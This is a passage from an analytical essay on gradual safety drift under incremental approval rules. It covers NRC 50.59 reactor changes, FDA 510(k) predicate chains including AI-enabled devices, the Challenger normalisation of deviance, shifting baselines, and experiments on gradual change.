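Most commenters preferred the version the NRC adopted, while others wanted an allowance of 20% or no review until the dose reached the limit. The fixed allowance would have restrained drift far better, because a plant starting at 25 rem would have needed 550 changes to reach the limit. The adopted rule is strictest for plants close to the limit. If the calculated dose to control room staff is 4 rem and the limit is 5, a change may add only 0.1 rem without approval.

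The figures for 10 and 20 changes are worst cases. Most changes do not affect the dose from any particular accident, some reduce it, and owners rarely have a reason to use the whole allowance. A plant at 267 rem would also be within a limit that the NRC set cautiously. The weakness is that nobody has to decide whether giving up 88% of the margin is acceptable. A single large increase, such as one from 25 to 65 rem, needs NRC approval, but two smaller changes could add up to the same increase without it.

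Rolling comparison can also penalise improvement, as some commenters noticed. Suppose an owner reduces a dose from 50 to 30 rem and later wants to make a change that would raise it to 60. Rolling comparison measures the increase from 30 rem, so it is 30 rem, which exceeds the allowance of 27 and requires approval. If the increase were measured from the original 50 rem, it would be 10 rem, well within the allowance of 25. Owners who expect to need flexibility later therefore have a small reason not to record an improvement.

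### Ceilings, barrier limits and calculation methods

For many accidents, the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's manual for its own reviewers, sets a guideline value well below the regulatory limit. This value works as a cumulative limit because owners need approval to exceed it, even if the increase is less than 10% of the remaining margin. For an accident while handling fuel, the guideline is 75 rem to the thyroid. An owner starting at 25 rem could go to 52.5 rem with one change and to 75 rem with another, but any further increase would need approval.

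This protection varies between accidents. If a tube breaks in a steam generator, the guideline is normally 10% of the regulatory limit. But it is the full limit if the cooling water already contains a burst of radioactive iodine when the tube breaks, so the long series of changes in the table would be possible. The NRC also allows about 0.1 rem for errors in calculation. A plant with a calculated dose of 77 rem, already above the guideline of 75, may go to 77.1 but not to 77.2. It is unclear from the NRC's example whether a later change could add another 0.1 rem.

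The limits on barriers are stricter. The main barriers in a power reactor are the metal tubes around the fuel, the walls of the cooling system and the containment building. During licensing, the NRC and the owner set limits for properties such as pressure, and the owner needs approval to exceed or change them, even to make them safer. The rule makes no exception for minimal increases beyond these limits. This is the rule's clearest use of a fixed reference, although an approved amendment can replace a limit with a new one.

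Owners may still use up the reserve between a plant's actual performance and these limits. The NRC gives the example of emergency pumps that, according to the safety analysis report, deliver 700 gallons of water a minute. Tests show that they now deliver only 500, but the owner calculates that this is enough to keep every barrier within its limits. The owner may leave the pumps as they are and change the figure in the report to 500. The plant has then lost a reserve that might have compensated for another fault or a mistake in the calculations, and the next change will be compared with a baseline of 500.

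Calculation methods need separate control because a new method can increase the calculated margin without any improvement to the plant. The NRC explained that an owner might otherwise revise an analysis, update the report and then show that a later change passes under the revised analysis. For example, if a new method reduces the calculated dose from 204 to 150 rem, the allowance for the next change rises from 9.6 to 15 rem.

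Under the final rule, an owner may alter part of a method only if the results are closer to the limit than before or "essentially the same". Otherwise the owner must use a method that the NRC has approved for the purpose. For example, engineers who calculate the effect of an earthquake on pipes have to assume a level of damping, which is how quickly the shaking dies down. Raising it from 0.5% to 2% lowers the calculated stress, so they need approval unless they adopt a complete method that already has it. The exception for results that are essentially the same still allows a little drift, because each change may shift the results slightly in the owner's favour.

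### Cumulative risk in Regulatory Guide 1.174

When owners do apply for approval, they can support the application with a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimates how often each would happen. The NRC explains how it uses such evidence in Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998. It regards an increase in the frequency of core damage as very small if it is less than one in a million per year. It may accept increases up to ten times as large if the plant's total frequency stays below about one in 10,000 per year.

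The guide also asks owners to track the cumulative effect of these changes, so that reviewers can consider a new increase together with earlier ones. Fifty increases of just under one in a million add up to almost one in 20,000 per year, which is half the guideline for the total. A reviewer who saw only the fiftieth application would call the increase very small, but would have a reason to look more closely if they also had the running total.

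Some commenters wanted the NRC to use the guide's figures to define a minimal increase under 50.59. The agency declined because it had written the guide for changes that its staff review. The guide also includes accidents more severe than those a plant must be designed to withstand, and it applies only to operating power reactors, whereas 50.59 also covers other facilities. These are good reasons not to copy the figures, but they are not reasons to avoid keeping a running total.

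The NRC asks owners to track the cumulative effects of changes that its staff already review, but not of changes that owners approve themselves. This gap is smaller if owners keep their risk models up to date, because the plant's total risk should then include the effects of self-approved changes. That depends on modellers including changes that someone has already judged too small to matter.

### San Onofre's replacement steam generators

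The best-known major redesign under 50.59 took place at the San Onofre plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in both working reactors between 2009 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new generators to fit in the same places as the old ones, but changed the design. Each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and the tubes were made from a different alloy. The designers removed a central supporting column to make room for more tubes and changed the structures that held the tubes in place. Edison obtained amendments for related changes to the technical specifications, but evaluated the new design itself under 50.59.

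On 31 January 2012, a tube in one reactor leaked after less than a year of operation. Edison shut the reactor down and found that fast-moving steam had made tubes vibrate and rub against each other. Eight tubes failed pressure tests. The other reactor was already shut for refuelling, and its tubes were also worn. Edison never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it announced that the plant would close permanently.

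An NRC inspection team reported in July 2012 that Mitsubishi's computer model had seriously underestimated the speed of the steam. The team found that Edison had evaluated the main design changes in line with 50.59, but left open whether Edison had needed approval for changes in calculation methods. The NRC later cited Edison for failing to verify that the design was adequate. In 2014, the NRC's inspector general criticised the agency for missing an opportunity to identify weaknesses in Edison's evaluation when NRC inspectors looked at it in 2009. NRC officials disagreed about whether Edison should have applied for an amendment.

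It is uncertain whether a full review before installation would have caught the fault. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the redesign was too extensive for 50.59. A license amendment would have given NRC specialists a reason to consider how the differences together affected the flow of steam. But the specialists would have received results from the same faulty model, and they do not usually repeat a manufacturer's calculations. Engineers also had little experience of tubes vibrating in this direction. A review would have improved the chances of finding the fault, but perhaps only slightly unless the NRC had run its own model.

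The San Onofre case involved one large redesign rather than a long series of small ones, so it is weak evidence about drift. It better shows how heavily the criteria depend on calculation. An owner who relies on a faulty model can conclude in good faith that accident frequencies, doses and barrier limits are all acceptable.

### Proposed changes in 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which it called the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The rule would keep the test of a minimal increase but amend 50.59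 in two ways.

Under the amendment, owners could use quantitative risk results to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment failure is minimal. In 1999, the NRC said that using risk models in this way would require more fundamental changes to the rule. Numbers would make drift easier to detect because people can add them up, which they cannot do with a series of statements that no increase was noticeable. Somebody would still have to keep the total, and the NRC's summary of the amendment does not include a cumulative limit.

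Owners could also change calculation methods that now need NRC review, provided they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models and estimating the uncertainty in the results. A rigorous programme might catch errors like the one in Mitsubishi's model and could allow owners to replace outdated methods sooner, but the change would also relax one of the main restraints on drift. An owner could adopt a method that calculates a lower dose, then use the larger allowance this creates for the next change, all without prior review. The NRC introduced the methods criterion in 1999 partly to prevent that sequence, so protection against drift would depend largely on how strictly it judged the owners' programmes.

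## What have chains of "substantially equivalent" medical devices shown?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most new medical devices by comparing them with devices already on the market. Many of those older devices were cleared the same way, so the clearances form chains, some of which researchers have traced back decades. Several chains start from products that nobody had to prove safe, and some include products that manufacturers later withdrew because they were injuring patients. The chains are good evidence that untested designs can spread through these comparisons, but weaker evidence that devices get gradually worse along a chain, because the studies mostly counted earlier devices and recalls rather than measuring how well each device worked.

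### How the 510(k) route works

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divided devices into three classes, with toothbrushes in Class I, infusion pumps in Class II, and the highest-risk devices in Class III. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the FDA examines evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. For most other devices that need a review, the manufacturer submits a 510(k) notification to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. In fiscal year 2013, the FDA cleared 2,895 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 44 (Shapiro, 2014, *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*).

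To clear a device, the FDA must find that it has the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

Congress expected this route to be minor and temporary, with reviewers comparing new devices to those on sale before 1976. But the FDA also accepted comparisons with devices it had cleared since then, a practice known as piggybacking. By 1989 the FDA worried that a court might reject piggybacking, and in 1990 Congress wrote it into law, as the Institute of Medicine (2011) recounts in *The 510(k) Clearance Process*. Manufacturers no longer have to trace a new device back to one from before 1976.

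If each device were at least as safe as the one before it, as this standard requires, safety could not decline along the chain. But reviewers rarely have clinical data on either device, so they can only establish something closer to "not noticeably less safe". Complications could therefore rise with each new device by an amount too small for laboratory tests to reveal, and these increases could add up.

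The use can also shift, because a new device must have the same general purpose as its predicate, but the manufacturer may sometimes market it for a different disease or group of patients. Even a perfect series of comparisons proves little if nobody assessed the first device.

Manufacturers choose their own predicates and need not choose the best. A cleared device stays available as a predicate unless the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded, and the Institute of Medicine found that the FDA had not used its powers widely. A device that its manufacturer voluntarily recalled can therefore still be a predicate. Manufacturers can also cite several predicates, such as one for the intended use and another for the technology, so a new device may combine features that no earlier device had together. An internal FDA analysis found that devices citing more than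 five predicates had more reports of harm on average, though this may be because those devices were more complicated.

### A hip with 95 ancestors

The DePuy ASR XL was part of an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), using the FDA's database and documents from the agency's freedom of information office. They found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 different components for the hip socket.

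Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that an unusually high number of patients needed further surgery. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. By then, about 93,000 people had received some type of ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed the high failure rate, since it had shown up in the Australian data after nine months.

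The ASR is a clear case of missing evidence but a less clear case of drift. The study that counted its 95 ancestors did not measure how much each device differed from the one before. The FDA could have made the same mistake with a single comparison to a well-tested hip if it had not asked for clinical data. Metal-on-metal hips were also in Class III, and Congress had intended them to go through premarket approval. Shapiro therefore regards them as a transitional problem that has no bearing on how well 510(k) works for moderate-risk devices. The transition was long, however, and 19 types of Class III device could still use the 510(k) route at the end of 2012.

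### Mesh that moved to another part of the body

Surgical mesh was in Class II, so Shapiro's objection does not apply to it. Surgeons implant mesh to reinforce weak tissue, for example when repairing a hernia. In the 1990s, the FDA cleared the ProteGen sling, a mesh for the pelvic floor. Its predicate was Mersilene, a polyester mesh developed for hernia repair that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*.

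ProteGen left the market after complication rates rose. Complications of this kind of mesh included erosion through the vaginal wall, chronic pain and, in some cases, death. *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* describes how other meshes, used for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs drop from their normal position, still reached patients based on ProteGen's clearance. The FDA moved these meshes into Class III in 2016. They are a better example of drift than the hip because reviewers could judge two meshes to be alike at each comparison while the place where surgeons implanted them changed.

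Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh had one predicate, and the predicates were about 4.5 years older on average. But the typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. Of the 400 earlier meshes in the network, 97% descended from six that were on sale before 1976. Mersilene alone had 183 descendants. Zargar and Carr found no clinical data in the FDA's public files on any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each.

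Three of the 400 were later recalled because of flaws in their design or materials that caused serious harm.

| Recalled mesh | Time on the market before recall | Descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Composix Kugel | 5 years | 24 |
| PROCEED Trilaminate | 3 years | 13 |
| PROCEED | 5 years | 10 |

Twelve of the 74 recent meshes with known predicates (16%) descended from at least one of these three. They do not necessarily share the flaws, because a manufacturer may have corrected the fault or cited the recalled mesh for an unrelated feature. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that inheritance is hard to quantify. The timing is more telling, because a faulty design could have descendants before anyone knew about the fault. Faults took three to five years to lead to a recall, about as long as a mesh took to become a predicate.

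### Recalled predicates and later recalls

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) identified 156 devices cleared under 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the most serious kind, for faults likely to cause severe harm or death, and the recall class is separate from the device class. The study identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

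A second, broader study of recalls found that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

Both results are correlations. Some kinds of device are dangerous whenever they fail, regardless of their predicates, and matching may not fully remove that difference. But a reviewer can treat a recalled predicate as a reason to examine a device more closely without knowing the cause.

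The second study also found that devices citing older predicates were less likely to be recalled, which counts against the view that the main problem with 510(k) is its reliance on old technology. One plausible explanation is that an older device's faults have had time to emerge, which is an argument for comparing new devices with ones that have long records. Another is that manufacturers may cite old predicates mainly for simple, mature products.

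### Predicate networks among AI-enabled devices

Most AI-enabled devices in the United States also reach the market through 510(k). *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) mapped the predicates of AI-enabled devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. Reviewers learn little about how a new algorithm will fail by comparing it with a conventional device or with an algorithm that does something else.

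Later cohorts look similar. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 such devices from 2024, of which 159 went through 510(k). Their predicates had been on the market for a median of only 2.2 years, and about a third of the predicates did not use AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* describes three intensive care devices whose predicates were intended for different conditions, parts of the body and types of scan.

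So far there is little sign that this has led to many recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the recalls came soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. But the low number of recalls is weak reassurance, because few people are checking and a missed diagnosis is harder to trace to a device than a broken hip implant. Researchers had tested only three of 1,357 cleared AI devices on patient outcomes, according to the title of a paper by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026).

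### The Institute of Medicine's verdict and the defence

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser on health policy, to review the 510(k) route. In 2011, the institute's committee found that the route establishes only that a new device is equivalent to an earlier one, which may never have been assessed for safety and effectiveness. It also found that the FDA's data systems were too poor for the agency to trace the decisions supporting a clearance. According to Shapiro, a lawyer who disagreed with the report, the committee concluded that comparison cannot ensure safety and effectiveness and that the route should be scrapped, but it is still in use.

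Defenders of the 510(k) pathway can point to recall rates. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covered 2008 to 2017, estimated that manufacturers recalled 12.6% of 510(k) devices within nine years, against 32% of devices with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reported that 80 (71%) of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). Critics cite this figure, but it is lower than the pathway's share of all devices the FDA reviews, which is about 98%.

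Neither figure shows which kind of review works better, because devices that need premarket approval are riskier to begin with. Recalls are also a crude measure of drift, because a device that is slightly worse than the earlier devices in its chain may never be recalled. A chain of comparisons is most likely to let through small declines like this.

The law also allows the FDA to go beyond a comparison on paper and require clinical data when a device uses different technology, and manufacturers must meet rules on production quality and reporting. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Kessler and Phillips, 2010) adds that by 2010 manufacturers rarely compared a new device directly with one from before 1976. On this view, the predicate sets a minimum standard that rises as products improve. The Institute of Medicine replied that nothing requires a manufacturer to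 use the higher standard. A product inferior to current devices can still qualify if its manufacturer finds an older predicate that it matches.

Kessler and Phillips also describe the European alternative, in which each device must meet a set of essential principles without being compared to another product. This is closer to re-baselining, but the data from England and Wales show that it did not keep the ASR hip out of Europe. Reassessing a device reveals a fault only if the assessment includes a test that can detect it.

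### Changes too small for a new clearance

Manufacturers also alter devices between clearances. The Institute of Medicine warned that poorly controlled changes can lead to device "creep", in which the product on sale differs significantly from the one the FDA cleared. Under 1997 guidance, manufacturers largely decided for themselves when changes had become significant enough to report. The FDA issued new guidance in 2011, but manufacturers argued that it would hugely increase the number of submissions, and Congress withdrew it the next year, according to the law firm Sidley (2017).

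The FDA tried again with *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (FDA, 2017). A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or if it greatly alters the intended use. The FDA advises manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version it most recently cleared, rather than the version on sale just before the change. If the changes since that clearance would together meet either test, the manufacturer should make a new submission, even if no single change would have required one. Manufacturers should assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. The new submission should also describe smaller changes made since the last clearance if they affect details that the original submission included. The FDA would expect it to mention a changed warning label, for example, but not a changed resistor.

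This combines a fixed reference with a cumulative limit, and most of the nuclear criteria have neither. It is only a partial remedy because the reference moves with every clearance. Suppose the threshold is 10 units and each change moves the device 3 units in the same direction. The first three changes need no submission, but the fourth brings the total to 12 and requires one. If the FDA clears that version, it becomes the new reference and the count restarts at zero. After five such clearances, the device is 60 units from where it began, and the FDA has judged each cleared version by comparing it with a predicate.

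The threshold is also a matter of judgement, since the FDA does not define "significantly" numerically. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets the threshold and keeps its reasoning on file, and FDA investigators can ask to see it. Like all FDA guidance, the advice is not binding.

*Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (FDA, 2017) applies the same principles to software. The FDA adds that traditional statistical methods cannot determine the probability of a software failure. If manufacturers cannot estimate the likelihood of harm, they should judge the risk by its severity alone. This makes it harder to dismiss a dangerous failure as too unlikely to matter.

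### Approving changes to AI devices in advance

A developer may want to retrain an AI model every few months, but AI devices that went through 510(k) in 2024 waited a median of 151 days for clearance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer specifies future updates to the algorithm and the FDA authorises them in advance, so that the manufacturer does not need a new clearance for each one. Almarie and colleagues found such plans in 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices from 2024, or 16.7%.

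Such a plan could make drift easier to control, because reviewers can see the whole list of changes before the manufacturer makes the first one. But approving each change separately is not enough, because ten optional updates allow 1,024 possible versions of the device (2^10), even if their order makes no difference. The FDA's general advice to assess changes both separately and in aggregate is therefore especially important for these plans, although nobody could test every combination.

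Retraining is harder to approve in advance because the data may not exist yet and nobody can test the resulting model. Reviewers can approve only the method and the test that each new version must pass. If the approved test requires each version to come within a small margin of the one before it, small losses can add up over many updates. They cannot add up in the same way if each version is compared with the one that the FDA originally reviewed, at least on the qualities that the test measures. Statisticians have simulated how different approval policies perform over a long series of updates to medical software.

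## Why do the people who approve the changes fail to notice the total?

One explanation is that each approval changes what reviewers regard as normal. The idea comes mainly from detailed studies of accidents. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people accept gradual change more readily than sudden change, and one of the two researchers who published the best-known experiments no longer stands by them.

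### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint, and the designers had not expected the gas to damage them. But engineers found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more after later flights.

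The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. Engineers would find damage, formally record it as a possible danger, analyse it and conclude that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle would then fly and return safely. When engineers next found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they also tried fixes such as a heat-resistant putty, and the safe returns suggested that these worked.

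Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation come to accept as ordinary what outsiders would see as a violation of the organisation's standards. It is a form of rolling comparison, though NASA mostly accumulated tolerance of damage rather than changes to the joint.

A safe return was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If one flight in 25 ended in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96^24, or about 38%. NASA therefore could not tell from its record whether the shuttle was very safe or very dangerous.

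Before the Challenger disaster, engineers and managers believed their analysis, and the successful flights seemed to confirm it. Vaughan found that nobody was playing "Russian roulette", in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Before Vaughan's book, the dominant explanation was groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Others suspected that managers had knowingly gambled.

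Engineers warned about the low temperatures before the launch, but they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. The earlier approvals, which had relied partly on the same engineers' analysis, weakened their case. Vaughan also blamed a culture that treated pressure to keep flying as normal, and an organisational structure that left senior reviewers with summaries in which each problem appeared to be solved.

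### Pressure towards a boundary that nobody can see

Vaughan's account explains how a standard can move, but not why it would keep moving towards danger. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered a general answer. He pictured an organisation's working practices as a point that can move within three boundaries. Beyond one boundary the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third it has an accident.

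Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move practice towards the accident boundary. People also keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. The pressures give these variations a direction, like the 60/40 lean in the arithmetic of small steps. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them going.

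People often cannot tell how close they are to the boundary, because dangerous systems usually have several safeguards. If one stops working, the others still prevent an accident, so nothing visible happens. Suppose a system has three independent safeguards, each run by a different department, and each fails one time in a hundred. All three then fail together one time in a million. If each department lets its safeguard deteriorate until it fails one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. The danger has grown a thousandfold, but each department has caused only a tenfold increase in failures of its own safeguard, which seldom have consequences.

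Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to decisions made at different times in separate parts of the operation. Shipyard work had added weight to the ferry, lorries were overloaded and there were too many passengers. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different, and put crews under time pressure. People making everyday decisions in one department could not see how those decisions combined with the ones made in other departments.

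Sidney Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, called this kind of movement "drift into failure" and argued that it accounts for much of the remaining risk in aerospace. A broken part or a careless person does not explain it well, because most of the people involved are doing their jobs normally. The reviewers may be drifting too. *The emergence of confused consensus*, a post on a pilots' forum, describes suppliers, regulators and managers drifting towards the limit of safe operation along with the operation they are supposed to protect.

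Dekker's best-known example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after the threads wore away in the mechanism that moved its horizontal stabiliser. The airline had extended the interval between lubrications in several steps that the regulator accepted, from about 700 flight hours in the mid-1980s to about 2,550 in 1996. No single step doubled the interval, but together they more than tripled it. The NTSB blamed insufficient lubrication and listed the longer interval and the FAA's approval of it as contributing causes.

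This is closer to cumulative drift than most of the evidence for Rasmussen's model, which concerns everyday working practices that nobody formally approved. His remedy suits both. Widening the margin may achieve little, because people adapt and use it up. Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundary explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it, as a cumulative limit does.

### Shifting baselines

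Reviewers retire or change jobs, and their replacements may never have seen the original system. In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named a similar problem "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there. If stocks fall by 20% during each of four successive careers, each generation sees a moderate decline, but 59% of the original stock is gone by the end.

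Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested this idea by surveying 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. The younger fishers had not seen the earlier abundance, so they did not notice its loss.

The same thing can happen when officials review changes to approved projects. *When projects change after assessment*, a conference paper on environmental assessment, warns of a "creeping baseline", a frame of reference that shifts and narrows over time. According to the paper, this is more likely when officials assess an amendment than an original project. Engineers have an advantage over fishers because they can consult old documents, but only if the organisation has kept them and reviewers have a reason to look.

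### Experiments on gradual and sudden change

These accounts suggest that people are more likely to accept a bad result if they reach it gradually. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants looked at photographs of a jar containing about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they believed the estimate was accurate to within 10%.

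One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then estimates of about $14 for the last six. The other group's estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the eleventh round. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates from then on, and the experimenters compared how often each group approved them.

In the first experiment, approvers received 4% of any estimate they approved. Estimates had a 10% chance of being checked, and the approver lost $5 if a checked estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents, while the average penalty for approving a false one was 50 cents, so participants had little to gain by doing so knowingly. Later experiments changed the payments to test whether money explained the result.

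| Experiment | Participants | How approvers earned money | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (two rounds only) | 74 | Same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

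In the second experiment, participants also made their own estimates after approving or rejecting other people's. Those who had seen the gradual rise gave an average of $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the other group. This suggested that the gradual rise had changed what they believed as well as what they were willing to approve.

There is now good reason to doubt these results, which would otherwise strongly support the theory. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind papers co-written by Francesca Gino, that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he had never had access to the raw data.

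In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) began presenting evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino had co-written. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, a Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in those four. Gino denies it. These findings do not show that anyone falsified the 2009 data, but the failed replication is enough reason not to rely on the percentages in the table.

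Other experiments mostly concern people's own dishonesty, and their results conflict. In one described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems for cash. Some were offered $2.50 per correct answer throughout, some nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and others an amount that rose gradually from $0.25. The researchers, Welsh and colleagues, reported that gradual increases made it easier for people to justify cheating. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reported four experiments with the opposite pattern, in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had already engaged in minor corruption.

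*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) is the study closest to professional review. In its first experiment, 65 financial controllers and 69 executive MBAs responded to a scenario in which some of them broke a minor rule before deciding whether to overstate earnings. Breaking the rule did not make them more likely to misreport, and it made them less likely to do so when the chief financial officer in the scenario was unkind and aggressive. In a second experiment, auditors who judged the same situations did not react to evidence of the earlier violation. This may not show a failure to consider history, since the first experiment's results suggest the auditors had little reason to treat the violation as a warning.

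None of these experiments asked engineers or regulators to approve a long series of technical changes. Participants in the jar task could check every estimate against the photograph, but a reviewer using rolling comparison usually has only the previous version, which should make gradual change harder to detect. Gradual change plausibly makes reviewers more lenient, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

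### Can anything count against the theory?

Drift is much easier to see after an accident. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the decisions that led to it and ignore those that pointed elsewhere. The starting point can also be arbitrary. SafetyRisk's *fallibility realised is not drift into failure* makes this criticism of a study that traced the drift behind New Zealand's Pike River mine disaster back three years. The objection is weaker if an organisation chooses its fixed reference in advance, because investigators then cannot move the starting point to suit their explanation.

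Accident studies also leave out organisations that drifted without having an accident. Suppose that 90% of organisations that have a major accident drifted beforehand, but that 75% of the others drifted too. If 1% of all organisations have such an accident in a decade, finding drift in an organisation raises its estimated risk from 1% to only 1.2%. Without a comparison group, even a hundred accident reports that all describe drift would be little help in estimating how dangerous it is.

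A theory that can explain every outcome is also hard to test. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that an accident may seem to disprove a theory of safety until someone reinterprets the accident to fit the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* examines the related theory that complex, tightly connected systems are prone to accidents. However long such a system runs safely, a supporter can say that the accident has not happened yet. Supporters of the theory of drift can say the same about an organisation that cuts its safety margins for decades without harm.

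Researchers could avoid this by making predictions in advance. They could measure how far each of a large group of similar plants or airlines had moved from its fixed references, then follow them all for years. If those that had moved furthest had no more serious incidents than the rest, after allowing for differences in size and technology, that would count against the claim that drift usually leads towards danger.

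To test whether gradual presentation misleads reviewers, researchers could randomly assign qualified reviewers to judge the same final design, either as one large change or as the last of twenty small ones. If both groups rejected it equally often in a large study, gradual presentation would not be what misleads them. A third group could review the twenty small changes with a running total. If this group approved the design as often as the group that saw the small changes without a total, the problem would lie in the approval rule or in commercial pressure rather than in a failure to notice the total change.

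Some evidence already supports that last possibility. Officials at both the FAA and the NRC pointed out the combined effect of many changes, and both agencies gave way when industry objected to adding the changes up.

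## Can a statistical approval rule prevent gradual deterioration?

A statistical approval rule can prevent gradual deterioration in the qualities it measures if each new version must perform acceptably against every previously approved version, not just the latest. Such a rule delays some good updates, and its guarantee may not hold if the population changes or developers reuse the same test data. Much of the theory comes from drug trials, where researchers were warning about gradual decline in 2003.

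### Non-inferiority trials and bio-creep

Most drug trials test whether a new treatment is better than a placebo or the usual treatment. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether it is not much worse than the usual treatment, which can be enough if the new one is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Researchers decide in advance the largest loss of benefit they will accept, called the non-inferiority margin. They then calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference between the treatments, and the new one passes if even the worst value is within the margin. For example, with a margin of 10 percentage points, a drug would pass if the range ran from a cure rate 8 points lower than the old drug's to one 2 points higher.

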